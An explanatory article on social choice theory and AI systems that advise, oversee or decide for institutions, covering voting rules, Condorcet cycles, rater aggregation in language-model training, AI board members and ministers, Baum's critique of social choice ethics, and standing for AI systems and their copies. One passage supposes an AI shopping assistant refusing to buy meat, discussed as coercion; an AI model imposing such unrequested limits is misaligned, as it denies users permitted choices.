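# Social choice and AI systems that advise, oversee or decide for human institutions

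## What social choice theory studies and what AI systems can do in a group's decision

Social choice theory studies procedures that turn the views of several people into one group decision. The people may be voters in a national election, judges on a panel, directors of a company or friends picking a restaurant. They may contribute votes, preferences, judgments about facts or measures of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as a cluster of models and results rather than a single theory. Economists, mathematicians, philosophers and political scientists built the field, and computer scientists joined them about twenty-five years ago.

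Governments and companies have begun to give AI systems a part in group decisions, from summarising what people want to sitting on a board. Whoever sets this up will want the outcome to reflect the group, which can mean many different things. Social choice theorists have been working out those meanings for more than two centuries.

### Rankings, profiles and voting rules

A committee of five must fill one post from four candidates: Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev. Each member writes an individual ranking, a list of all the options from best to worst without ties. Together, the members' rankings form the profile. The profile below comes from *Voting Rules*, a Harvard lecture (Procaccia and Singh, 2026), with names in place of letters.

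| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ana | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
| Second | Ben | Ben | Carla | Ben | Ben |
| Third | Carla | Carla | Dev | Dev | Carla |
| Fourth | Dev | Dev | Ana | Ana | Ana |

A voting rule takes a profile and returns a winner or a group ranking. The most familiar one, plurality, counts only first places. Here it elects Ana, who has two first places while each of the others has one, even though three of the five members put Ana last.

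A majority vote compares two options and picks the one that more members prefer. Ben beats Ana by three votes to two, and beats both Carla and Dev by four to one. That makes Ben the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher and mathematician.

His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda preferred to add up points. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option below it on each ballot. Ben collects 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11 points, Carla 8, Ana 6 and Dev 5, so Ben also wins under this method.

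The two ideas can lead to different winners. Suppose the committee had three members, two who ranked the candidates Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and one who ranked them Ben, Carla, Dev, Ana. Ana would win every head-to-head vote by two to one, but Ben would win the Borda count by 7 points to 6, because nobody ranks him lower than second. Condorcet and Borda argued over cases like this, and the debate is still open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

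Theorists use axioms to compare voting rules without working through endless examples. An axiom in this field is a precisely stated property that a voting rule may or may not have. For example, a rule satisfies anonymity if the result stays the same when two members swap ballots. Plurality and the Borda count satisfy anonymity, but a rule that always elects member 1's favourite does not. Elsewhere in mathematics an axiom is something assumed to be true, but here it is closer to a demand, and people can disagree about whether a good rule should meet it.

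So far we have assumed that members report their true rankings. Strategic voting means reporting a false ranking to get a result one likes better. Members 4 and 5 in the table both prefer Ben to Ana, but plurality would elect Ana if everyone voted truthfully. If both move Ben to the top of their ballots, Ben wins with three first places, which both members prefer.

### The Condorcet cycle

The committee of five was lucky to have a Condorcet winner. Three people and three options are enough to produce a group that has none. Let X rank the options A, B, C; let Y rank them B, C, A; and let Z rank them C, A, B. Then hold the three possible majority votes:

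- A against B: X and Z prefer A, and Y prefers B, so A wins by two to one.
- B against C: X and Y prefer B, and Z prefers C, so B wins by two to one.
- C against A: Y and Z prefer C, and X prefers A, so C wins by two to one.

Majorities in a group of three prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Whichever option the group chooses, two members prefer the same alternative. The Borda count produces a tie, with 3 points for each option.

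Each of the three members has a clear favourite and a consistent order, and could act on it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* shows that the problem arises only when their rankings are combined by majority, which leaves the group unable to name a best option.

A cycle also gives power to whoever sets the agenda. Suppose the chair holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second. If the chair starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. Starting with B against C makes A the final winner, and starting with C against A makes B the final winner. The chair can therefore choose the outcome by setting the order of the votes, even though the members' rankings stay the same.

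If every possible profile were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the numbers of voters and options grew, and large electorates would often produce them. But real opinions cluster, and research collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy indicates that even small systematic departures from equal likelihood can make cycles much rarer. A designer should probably make sure the procedure can handle a cycle, without expecting one at every meeting.

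### From the Roman senate to computer science

People faced these problems long before there was a theory of them. *Introduction to Computational Social Choice*, by Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, describes a letter that the Roman senator Pliny the Younger wrote in 105 AD. The senate had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute a number of prisoners. Acquittal had the most supporters but not a majority. A senator who wanted a harsh punishment then withdrew the proposal to execute, and its supporters switched to banishment, which easily beat acquittal. Acquittal would have won a plurality vote on all three proposals.

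Borda proposed his count in 1770. The cycle comes from Condorcet's 1785 *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*, though his example was more complicated than the one above. For a long time afterwards, most work on voting either proposed a rule or criticized someone else's.

In 1951, the American economist Kenneth Arrow changed the method by writing down a short list of axioms and asking which of all possible rules could satisfy them together. His answer and a later theorem about strategic voting by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite set limits on what any rule can do when there are three or more options.

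Computational social choice, the branch that links this work to computer science, formed in the early 2000s. In the late 1980s, its forerunners John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that a voting rule can make it too hard for a manipulator to compute which false ballot to cast. They also showed that the same kind of difficulty can make some rules impractical for honest use. Researchers in the branch now study how to compute winners efficiently, and they apply voting rules inside software, such as systems that make recommendations to groups or combine the work of many online contributors. Brandt and colleagues regard such low-stakes settings as a good testbed because a designer can change the voting rule far more easily than a country can change its elections.

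### Language models and the people who rate them

Many of the AI systems that institutions now consult contain a large language model, a program that developers first train to continue text, using enormous amounts of writing from the internet. The developers then show people pairs of the model's answers, ask which is better, and train a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

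Social choice enters at the second step. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) observe that the standard method assumes a single true scale of quality behind all the ratings. But raters disagree, and fitting one reward model to all their ratings merges their views in a way that is hard to inspect. Conitzer and colleagues ask which people do the rating, what criteria they use and how developers combine their answers. A board that consults a language model relies indirectly on those raters' judgments, usually without knowing who the raters were.

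### Seven roles for an AI system

An AI system can have several roles in a group's decision, listed here from the one that gives the system the least formal authority to the one that gives it the most. The examples of recording views, drafting a text and standing in for a voter come from research, and the others come from governments or state bodies.

1. Recording views: the system asks people what they want and turns their answers into something a voting rule can count. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a language model could convert a free-form comment into a partial ranking, and they point to a 2023 proposal by Li and colleagues to use language models for the questioning itself.
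2. Drafting a shared text: the system writes a statement on the group's behalf, which the members can accept, amend or reject. Conitzer and colleagues cite work by Fish and colleagues, also from 2023, on learning people's preferences from texts they supply and generating responses that represent them well.
3. Advising members: the system supplies analysis or a recommendation, and people decide. The United Arab Emirates chose this role for its National Artificial Intelligence System. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government* carried the decision to make it an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of all federal entities and government companies, from January 2026.
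4. Standing in for a voter: an AI proxy predicts or casts a particular person's vote. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, summarise a chapter by Talmon and colleagues that comes close to this, on using AI to support proxy voting and to help people delegate their votes.
5. Holding a vote: the system has a ballot of its own, alongside the human members. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund announced such a member in Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). The system, SKAI, runs on a Kazakh language model, and the fund gave it access to board decisions going back to 2008.
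6. Overseeing officials: an AI overseer checks the conduct of officials or organisations and raises alarms or blocks decisions. Albania appointed an AI system named Diella as minister to oversee public procurement, according to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025). Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the appointment as a way to help eliminate corruption.
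7. Deciding alone: the system's output takes effect without anyone's approval. The nearest example is again Diella, and only as a plan. Reuters reported that it would award all the tenders through which the government hires private companies.

That last example is shaky. *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes an arrangement in which Diella helps to draft requirements, set price limits and check bidders' documents, and a human procurement expert reviews its recommendations at each stage before they become official. That would make Diella an adviser, despite its title of minister. Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement* quotes Rama describing a process in which "a very high percentage" of steps involve no humans. A human could still sign off at the end of such a process, so his remark doesn't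 settle which role Diella has.

In Kazakhstan, too, an AI system's formal title is a weak guide to what it does. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the government's account of SKAI's first board meeting, describes SKAI as a member with voting rights. In that account, SKAI did the work of an analyst, providing figures that showed the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% compared with the same nine months of the previous year, to 721 billion tenge. The account does not mention a vote by SKAI.

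A system with a modest role may also have a large effect. Suppose a language model summarises several hundred comments into a list of options for a committee and leaves one out. Nobody will vote on the missing option, and its removal can change which of the remaining options wins, as the example of Pliny's senate shows. The list therefore ranks roles by the authority that an institution formally hands over. A system's influence on the result depends on how the members use its output, which has to be assessed case by case.

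### A public body with 55 stakeholders

An invented example makes the choices easier to see. A regional authority buys roads, software and school meals through tenders, which are published invitations for companies to bid. It has acquired an AI system that checks each tender for signs of favouritism, such as a requirement that only one company could meet or a price far from the usual range. The system will sometimes raise a false alarm and sometimes miss a crooked tender. The authority has 55 stakeholders, among them procurement officers, auditors, suppliers and residents, and it must choose one of five policies for what happens when the system finds something suspicious:

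- Policy A: the system cancels the tender by itself.
- Policy B: the system sends a private note to the procurement officer in charge, who decides what to do.
- Policy C: the system publishes its warning, and the tender goes ahead.
- Policy D: the system freezes the tender until the head of the authority clears it.
- Policy E: the system passes the file to an independent auditor, who decides whether the tender goes ahead.

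The policies give the system different amounts of authority. Under A it decides alone, and under B it does little more than advise. Under C, D and E it acts as an overseer that alerts the public, the head of the authority or an auditor. A supplier who fears false accusations and an auditor who has seen years of rigged bids could reasonably rank the five policies very differently.

Five options can be ranked in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders and compared in ten head-to-head votes, so the 55 stakeholders can disagree in many ways. The authority has to decide whether these 55 are the right people to ask (standing), how to find out what each wants (measurement) and how to combine their answers (aggregation).

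## Deciding whether an AI system should follow the group's views

The regional authority's engineers could decide that a rigged tender is worse than a delayed one and build in policy A without consulting the 55 stakeholders. They would then be using a predetermined view, an ethical standard that designers build in without first asking society. Consulting the stakeholders seems fairer, and it also seems to spare the engineers from taking a moral position.

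Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute thinks that asking the group is only somewhat fairer and doesn't spare the engineers from making ethical choices. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020, first published online in September 2017) examines the view that an AI system should act on the aggregate ethical views of society, which he calls social choice ethics. Its main examples are self-driving cars and imagined superintelligent machines, but the argument also applies to a procurement system.

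### Coherent extrapolated volition and bottom-up ethics

Baum found social choice ethics in two proposals whose supporters rarely described them that way. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one of them, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in 2004 for a machine intelligent enough to take over the world. He did not want its programmers to choose its values. They would instead program it to work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and to act on the combined result. A resident who opposes a new water plant because of a false rumour would count as a supporter if knowing the truth would change her mind.

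Bottom-up ethics, which Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and colleagues described in the 2000s, has a machine learn right and wrong by interacting with others, roughly as a child does. In the top-down approach, programmers specify a standard at the start. A bottom-up procurement system might study ten years of tenders and copy what auditors decided about them. Its standard would combine the auditors' views without a vote, giving more weight to auditors who had handled more files and none to suppliers or residents.

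Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and bottom-up ethics both have a machine turn the views of many people into one standard, which is the structure of a social choice problem. Yet when Baum searched the writing on these two proposals for discussions of social choice, he found only one, a brief treatment from 2010.

### Why designers cannot "let the AI figure it out"

The argument runs in five steps:

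1. Society has no single aggregate ethical view. The same society yields many, depending on whose views are included, how they are found out and how they are combined.
2. These aggregate views can lead an AI system to behave very differently, in some cases catastrophically.
3. Before a system can act on society's views, someone therefore has to settle standing, measurement and aggregation.
4. The system cannot settle them by asking society, because it would first need to know whom to ask, how to ask and what to do with conflicting answers.
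5. So the designers must settle them, and in doing so they make ethical decisions.

Baum supports the opening claim partly with the Condorcet cycle, in which the group's choice among X, Y and Z depends on the procedure even though each member's ranking stays fixed. Measuring views is difficult even for one person. A committed environmentalist may drive fast, so a car trained on her driving would learn something different from one trained on her answers about how she ought to drive.

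People are most tempted to resist step 4. Suppose the authority told its system to ask the stakeholders who should count as a stakeholder. The system would have to send that question to somebody, and if it went to the present 55, companies outside the region would have no say in whether they count. Baum compares this with women's suffrage. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

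The comparison also slightly supports the other side, since an electorate that excluded women did eventually include them. A process can therefore correct its own membership, and a designer who doubts the initial choices can allow them to be revised. The starting group would hardly matter if every plausible one would eventually vote for the same membership, but there is no general reason to expect that. Insiders can repeatedly vote to keep others out, and even if they eventually admit them, they decide when to do so.

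### Three justifications for following society

Why would a designer want to follow society's views in the first place? Baum considers three justifications and treats them quite differently.

The procedural justification is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Yudkowsky relied on it when he wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Baum respects the sentiment but thinks it is a weak justification, because designers still impose their own views about whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. A powerful system also affects people who cannot have a say, such as those not yet born. He concludes that social choice at most reduces how much designers impose.

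A designer who would rather not work through ethical questions can appeal to the abstention justification and leave them to society. In a more respectable version of this argument, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm observed in 2012 that every moral theory humans have produced faces serious objections, and suggested that a superintelligent machine might find a better one. Baum rejects the abstention justification outright, because the designer must still think about ethics at some length to decide whose views count and how.

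The wise crowd justification is that many people's views produce better results than one person's. Baum leaves open whether this is true, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that large parts of humanity may have "base or evil preferences", in which case consulting more people could make things worse. Baum's own objection is that anyone who calls the crowd's ethics better needs a standard to judge by. Taking that standard from the crowd would be circular, and taking it from anywhere else means adopting a predetermined view, which the procedural justification was meant to avoid. A designer therefore cannot comfortably use both justifications.

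The tension is milder where there are facts to check. Investigators may eventually establish whether an official wrote a tender to suit one company, so the authority can score a crowd's guesses against their findings. It has no similar way to score the crowd's opinion on how many honest tenders the system should be allowed to delay to catch a rigged one.

Condorcet's jury theorem is the usual mathematical argument for trusting a majority's judgment. Suppose each voter independently picks the correct one of two options with the same probability *p*. The majority in a group of three is then correct with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.6 this is 64.8%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. With *p* = 0.4 it is 35.2%, and larger groups do even worse.

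In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025; Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum) doubt that the theorem helps a defender of social choice much. Real voters are seldom independent of each other, and the theorem could also support a vote among experts. It also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is awkward for a designer who turned to the group because nobody could say whether moral questions have correct answers.

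Seth Baum argues that designers have two options. They can use social choice, rely on the weakened procedural justification, and defend their decisions on standing, measurement and aggregation separately. Or they can adopt a predetermined view and defend that, which may be no harder. The resulting systems may behave alike. A car that uses social choice and gives future generations standing would probably drive to save energy, as would a car built to maximise everyone's welfare, if "everyone" includes future generations. If designers leave future generations out, either car might go faster. Baum wants designers to focus on decisions like whether to count future people, which can matter more than whether to use social choice.

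### How much a designer still imposes

This argument is persuasive against anyone who hopes to avoid imposing a view, but less so as a reason to treat social choice as equivalent to a predetermined view, because if social choice reduces how much designers impose, the size of the reduction matters.

The power that comes from setting the voting rule seems to depend mostly on how much the group disagrees. Suppose all 55 stakeholders put policy E first. E then wins under plurality, under the Borda count and in every head-to-head vote, so choosing among those rules changes nothing, whereas engineers with a predetermined view could still have installed policy A. If the stakeholders are instead split like X, Y and Z, whoever sets the rule or the order of the votes has nearly as much power as someone who picks the policy outright. Seth Baum accepts part of this, noting that aggregation is irrelevant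 where people agree.

A designer can get a rough idea of where a particular group falls. The authority could collect its stakeholders' views, run them through several defensible combinations of standing, measurement and aggregation, and count how many different policies win. If the same policy wins every time, the designers have imposed little. If almost every combination produces a different winner, Baum's conclusion holds for that group. The test doesn't help a designer who wants to avoid making these choices, because someone has to judge which combinations are defensible.

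It also matters when the designer chooses the rule. The chair who exploited the Condorcet cycle knew the rankings before choosing the agenda. A designer who commits to a rule before seeing any ballots, and can't easily guess them, has much less opportunity to steer the result. Someone who builds in a predetermined view, by contrast, knows which standard will win before consulting anyone.

### The democratic imposition problem

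Even a designer who does not want to steer the result imposes the procedure for reaching it. A stakeholder who thinks that experts should settle procurement policy, or that the law already has, may never have agreed to a vote. A democratic procedure needs a justification that it cannot provide for itself, which is known as the democratic imposition problem. Steingrüber and Baum describe much the same difficulty as a bootstrapping problem. Any procedure that deserves to be called democratic rests on assumptions, such as that votes should be free and equal, which some of the people it affects might reasonably reject. If the procedure lacks justification, so does its result. They add that people who disagree deeply may only agree on principles too thin to regulate an AI system, and that whoever fills in the missing detail again imposes a choice on them.

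How serious this is depends on whether people can go elsewhere. On Steingrüber and Baum's account, an AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce its user if the user can easily switch to another assistant or walk to a shop. If that assistant became the only practical way to buy food, the people who set its rules would restrict everyone's freedom. An institution's AI system is usually closer to this last case. A company that wants to build the region's roads, for example, has to deal with the region's procurement system. Conitzer and colleagues find the same limit when they consider giving separate AI systems to groups that disagree. Friends who disagree can eat at different restaurants, but a federal government that wants one system for all its citizens can't divide the country.

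One way to reduce the imposition is to get people's consent to the most important rules. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, reports such a proposal by Mahendra Prasad, who argued in 2018 that social choice is necessary because people disagree about ethical values. Prasad divides an AI system's rules into tiers. Designers may delegate the rules for low-level tasks, but the system's "constitution", which sets its fundamental goals and how it is governed, needs stronger endorsement, such as a vote. In the procurement example, stakeholders would approve the choice among the five policies and the voting rule, and the engineers would decide how to store the files.

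Someone must still decide how to hold the vote on the constitution and who takes part. Gabriel recognizes that this risks a regress and does not claim to remove that risk. He suggests that public discussion could at least compare the rival procedures and build support for those that do best.

A public body is better placed than the designer of a superintelligence to stop the regress, because it already has a statute, a board and courts that can overrule it, and its stakeholders live under those procedures whether or not an AI system arrives. This doesn't justify the procedures to everyone, and statutes leave people out as well. But a machine carrying out CEV for all humanity would have no comparable institution to fall back on, so the argument is probably a stronger objection to CEV than to an AI system inside a ministry.

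### What defenders of social choice reply

Conitzer and colleagues expect that using social choice deliberately will make the system fairer, because it includes a broader group of people, and more accurate on questions of fact, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. They also expect more people to accept it. They warn that improvised methods could produce systems that marginalise whole groups and create a basis for conflict.

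Their questions about raters and feedback cover much the same ground as Seth Baum's three decisions. He treats those decisions as a reason to doubt the project, while they treat them as a research agenda. Both reactions are reasonable, and choosing between them would take practical evidence on whether people see a system as more legitimate when its designers have consulted them, and whether the system makes fewer mistakes as a result. Those benefits could be real even if the consultation leaves designers with a lot of power.

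Designers may also be unable to avoid social choice. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that aligning an algorithm becomes a social choice problem as soon as its decisions affect more than one person. In their view, the standard way of training language models on human comparisons largely sidesteps this problem and does poorly by the standards of social choice theory. A ministry that buys such a model is already following the views of the people who rated its outputs, even if it didn't intend to. This strengthens the case for choosing the procedure openly and supports Baum's claim that someone has always made the choice already.

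Another advantage of consulting people is that designers can do it again when society's values change. Freedman (2026), one of Conitzer's co-authors, proposes a way to update a language model when this happens. Developers train a small reward model for each rater by mixing a shared set of components in different proportions. These models then act as a jury and vote on candidate answers. When values shift, the developers keep the components and estimate new proportions instead of retraining the whole system. Designers could also rewrite a predetermined view, but it has no such link to public opinion. The fixed components also limit the jury, since new proportions can only express values that those components can represent.

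CEV has had defenders of its own against the charge that group preferences don't add up. Under *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, an anonymous post from 2013 on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Qiaochu Yuan suggested that a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi was more relevant than Arrow's. Harsanyi assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, chooses consistently between gambles, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's score for an option must then be a weighted sum of its members' scores:

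*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Since every option gets a number, a cycle is impossible. But the theorem doesn't specify the weights, so the designer has to choose them instead of a voting rule. That means deciding how much each person counts and how to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's.

A defender could also accept that the choice is arbitrary but argue that this doesn't matter if every sensible version of CEV leads to a good world. This is a fair reply, but it works only if none of the versions would be terrible, and the second step of Seth Baum's argument is that some would be. Some arbitrariness seems tolerable in a decision with modest stakes, such as whether an alert goes to an auditor or to the head of the authority.

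### Combining moral theories and combining people's views

So far, "following the group" has meant combining different people's views. A system can instead combine moral considerations or moral theories without polling anyone. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes social aggregation, which combines people's judgments, from moral aggregation, which combines the morally relevant features of the options.

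One example is a content moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Removing the post protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Keeping it fails to protect her dignity, but the picture is in the public domain and historically important. A system that counts favourable points scores removal at 1 and keeping at 2, so the post stays. If any unfavourable point vetoes an option, neither option is permissible. Even if everyone agreed on these considerations, they would still need to choose how to weigh them.

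They also describe how a system can score an option when it is unsure which moral theory is right. It multiplies each theory's score for the option by the probability that the theory is correct, then adds up the results. The option with the highest total can differ from the one that would win a vote, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| | Weight | Score for removing | Score for keeping |
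|---|---|---|---|
| Theory that stresses dignity | 60% | 5 | 2 |
| Theory that stresses historical memory | 40% | 1 | 8 |

Removing the post scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and keeping it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the system keeps the post. If 100 people vote instead, 60 of whom hold the dignity theory and 40 the other, removal wins by 60 to 40. The weighted sum accounts for how much is at stake under each theory, but the scores must be comparable between theories, and someone has to supply the probabilities. Gabriel points out that whoever supplies them would still have to convince people who reasonably hold different probabilities. A vote needs only rankings, but it treats a slight preference like a strong one.

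Kevin Baum and Slavkovik side with Seth Baum against Conitzer and colleagues. They argue that social aggregation moves the moral decisions elsewhere, often to where they are harder to see, such as inside a trained model. This criticism is slightly unfair to Conitzer and colleagues, who list many of those decisions themselves and want developers to make them openly. Conitzer and colleagues even consider a design that treats ethical principles as voters ranking a system's answers, which would use the tools of social choice for something close to moral aggregation.

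The two positions are closer than they seem, because Kevin Baum and Slavkovik would keep social aggregation but want its assumptions stated and open to challenge and revision. They also think some decisions belong to individuals. If a man wants his own phone to block nude images, it would be wrong to overrule him just because most users feel differently.

### Questions to answer before choosing

A mixed arrangement is often the most plausible one. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgment with public input, at least in some settings, along with safeguards against a single AI system that everyone must use. Gabriel thinks designers may need to build in limits on oppressive practices even where a society supports them. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices as normal. A designer deciding how much to leave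 to the group could start with these questions:

- Which parts of the decision are factual? The authority can test the system's warnings against later investigations. Stakeholders have a stronger claim to decide how many false alarms are worth tolerating.
- What would be unacceptable however many people voted for it? If the authority would never let its system accuse companies because of their owners' nationality, it holds a predetermined view on that point and should say so.
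- Does the matter belong to the group at all? A procurement officer's preferred layout for alerts probably doesn't need 55 opinions.
- Can the people it affects go elsewhere? Suppliers and residents mostly can't, which gives them a stronger claim to be consulted.
- Who has a stake but cannot answer? The residents who will use a road in forty years have an interest in how well a contractor builds it. Someone must speak for them, or a built-in rule must protect them.
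- Would the result change under another defensible procedure? If it would, the designers should publish the alternatives and explain their choice.
- Who authorised the designers to decide this, and who can reverse it? Engineers who build in policy A without asking anyone need an answer just as much as engineers who organise a vote.

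## Deciding whose views count

The choice of whom to include in the regional authority's list of 55 stakeholders may have settled the outcome. Suppose a smaller authority is choosing between two policies, the private note to the procurement officer (B) and the independent auditor (E). Its nine suppliers all prefer the note, and its sixteen officials and residents prefer the auditor by 10 to 6. The note wins by 15 to 10 if suppliers have standing, and otherwise the auditor wins.

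A vote can't settle whether suppliers should vote, because someone must first decide who takes part in that vote. An AI system that asks society whose views to count has the same problem, since it must first choose whom to ask. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) describe the regress, in which the right group must decide democratically who belongs, but an earlier group must have chosen that group democratically, and so on without end. In 1983 F. G. Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes about its own boundaries.

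Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that Whelan confuses democracy as a method of deciding with democracy as an ideal. Nobody should expect the method to determine who takes part. That depends on the ideal that led people to adopt it, so a utilitarian, for example, would pick whichever electorate makes people best off. This stops the regress because membership is settled by an argument rather than another vote. The authority still has to make that argument, and people with a different ideal can reject it.

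### Officials, bidders, taxpayers and neighbours

The all-affected principle is the most popular answer. As Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, put it, anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom the decision binds, meaning that they must obey it or face a penalty. A more traditional answer limits the vote to citizens. The three give different electorates for an AI system that checks tenders:

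| | All affected | All bound | Citizens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement officers | Yes | Yes | If citizens |
| Foreign bidders | Yes | Yes, once they bid | No |
| Resident taxpayers | Yes | Disputed: they must pay, but the system gives them no orders | If citizens |
| A town across the border, downstream of a new dam | Yes | No | No |

Giving a say only to citizens can exclude people whom a decision harms. Arrhenius imagines the United States holding a referendum on whether to test a nuclear weapon in Nevada or beside the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. Americans vote for the border, and the result is acceptable under the citizens-only rule. The all-subjected principle has a similar gap. Swedish law on reactor maintenance does not bind the Danes who live across the water, so the principle gives them no say in it, even though an accident could harm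 them.

The all-affected principle includes the town but would require a different electorate for every tender. Arrhenius accepts that this is impossible in practice and treats the principle as an ideal to approximate. The authority could choose one panel for the general policy and add neighbours for projects near the border.

Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, rejects all three as general principles. A hiring decision affects the candidates more than anyone, but it would be absurd to let them vote on it. A teacher's rules bind her pupils, but the pupils don't set the exam. In her view, who should decide depends on the purpose of the activity, the values at stake and what is feasible.

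Bidders are like job candidates when an authority decides who wins a contract. The comparison is weaker when it decides what should follow an alert, because honest bidders know better than anyone the harm a false accusation does. But dishonest bidders would vote for the weakest check. A reasonable compromise is to hear suppliers before choosing the policy and let them appeal against alerts, but give them no vote. The authority should then tell them that it is only consulting them. On Arrhenius's tentative definition, a person has influence only if the group's choice could, in some possible situation, depend on that person's preference.

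Suppliers already under contract have a better claim to a say. Valentini argues that many EU citizens had moved to Britain on the understanding that their rights there were secure, and then had no vote in the 2016 referendum that put those rights in doubt. When someone changes the terms of a deal, the other parties should either take part in the change or keep their old rights. A builder halfway through a ten-year agreement could make the same argument if the authority introduced automatic cancellation.

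Standing could also come in degrees. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss giving people more votes on decisions that affect them more. In procurement, this would favour a company bidding for a huge contract over a resident who pays a few euros towards it, which is a bad feature in a safeguard against corruption. They also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions, so that a resident could save votes for the road outside her house.

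### Hard cases for standing

Designers can give people standing, meaning that their views count, without noticing. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whichever Twitter users talked to it, and some of them soon taught it obscenities. Baum treats letting these users teach Tay as a decision about standing.

Tay's users raise the question of whether to include people with destructive views. Including them could make a system cruel or dangerous, and some democracies already bar convicted felons from voting. But someone has to define who is unfit, and Baum points out that ideas about madness have changed dramatically. The authority can avoid judging anyone's character by using a narrower test, such as a court conviction for rigging bids.

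About a quarter of people were under 15 when Baum wrote. Including children would move a system towards the opinions of the young, who are, for example, more accepting of gay and transgender people. Baum thinks leaving children out may not matter much if their parents have standing. That seems right for roads, but less so for school meals, because it is the children who eat them.

Future generations have no such protection, because living people tend to care less about distant events. Giving them standing would make the authority more likely to choose a road that lasts forty years over a cheaper one that lasts ten. But Earth may stay habitable for billions of years, so if each future person had one vote, they would vastly outnumber the living. Living people would have to cast those votes by guessing what their descendants want, so whoever did the guessing would hold the real power. Reserving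 a few seats for representatives of future generations seems more workable.

Baum's example for animals is a robot that manages livestock. If it learns only from farm managers, it may treat the animals worse than human farmhands would, since farmhands sometimes feel sorry for them. If the animals have standing too, it may treat them better, produce less meat or even conclude that it should set them free. In the school meals tender, standing for animals might mean less meat, or meat from farms that treat animals better.

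Giving less weight to less intelligent creatures would limit the animals' influence, but Baum warns that the same reasoning would give humans less weight than a more intelligent AI system. Scholars disagree about whether AI systems should have standing at all. The legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard would grant legal standing to an AI system that has complex interaction skills, is conscious of itself and can pursue a group's benefit. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would avoid building machines that deserve standing. According to Baum, if we avoid building them we might lose some of the most useful systems, and if we build them we might deny them a status they deserve. An institution can also give an AI system a vote without settling whether it should have standing, as Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund did.

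### What happens when a voter can be copied

Suppose 1,000 people and one AI system have one vote each, so the system holds 0.1% of the votes. Its owner then makes 1,001 copies of it. There are now 1,002 AI voters, and at first they all vote alike. The table compares three ways to count them, with the cap set at 10% for illustration.

| Rule | People's votes | AI votes | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
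| One vote per copy | 1,000 | 1,002 | 50.05% |
| One vote per original | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| All AI systems share at most 10% | 1,000 | 111.1 | 10% |

If each copy of an AI system gets one vote, AI systems can outvote all humans combined. They rarely need that many votes to change the result. If people split 550 to 450, 101 AI voters (one system and 100 copies of it) can make the smaller side win.

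If all copies of a system share one vote, an owner gains no votes by simply copying it, but the rule requires a test of what counts as a copy. An owner could retrain each copy slightly and present it as a new system. Copies can also diverge through ordinary use. After five years, one that has worked with auditors may judge tenders differently from one that has worked with road builders, and it seems arbitrary to make them share a vote because they started out identical.

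A cap avoids the need for such a test, but the percentage is arbitrary. Even at 10%, the AI systems could overturn the 550 to 450 result. A developer could also still gain influence within the cap by copying its system, since a rival's single system would get just 1/1,003 of the AI share. And if the systems deserve standing, a cap denies them an equal vote only because they are numerous. Baum compares excluding them for that reason to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority.

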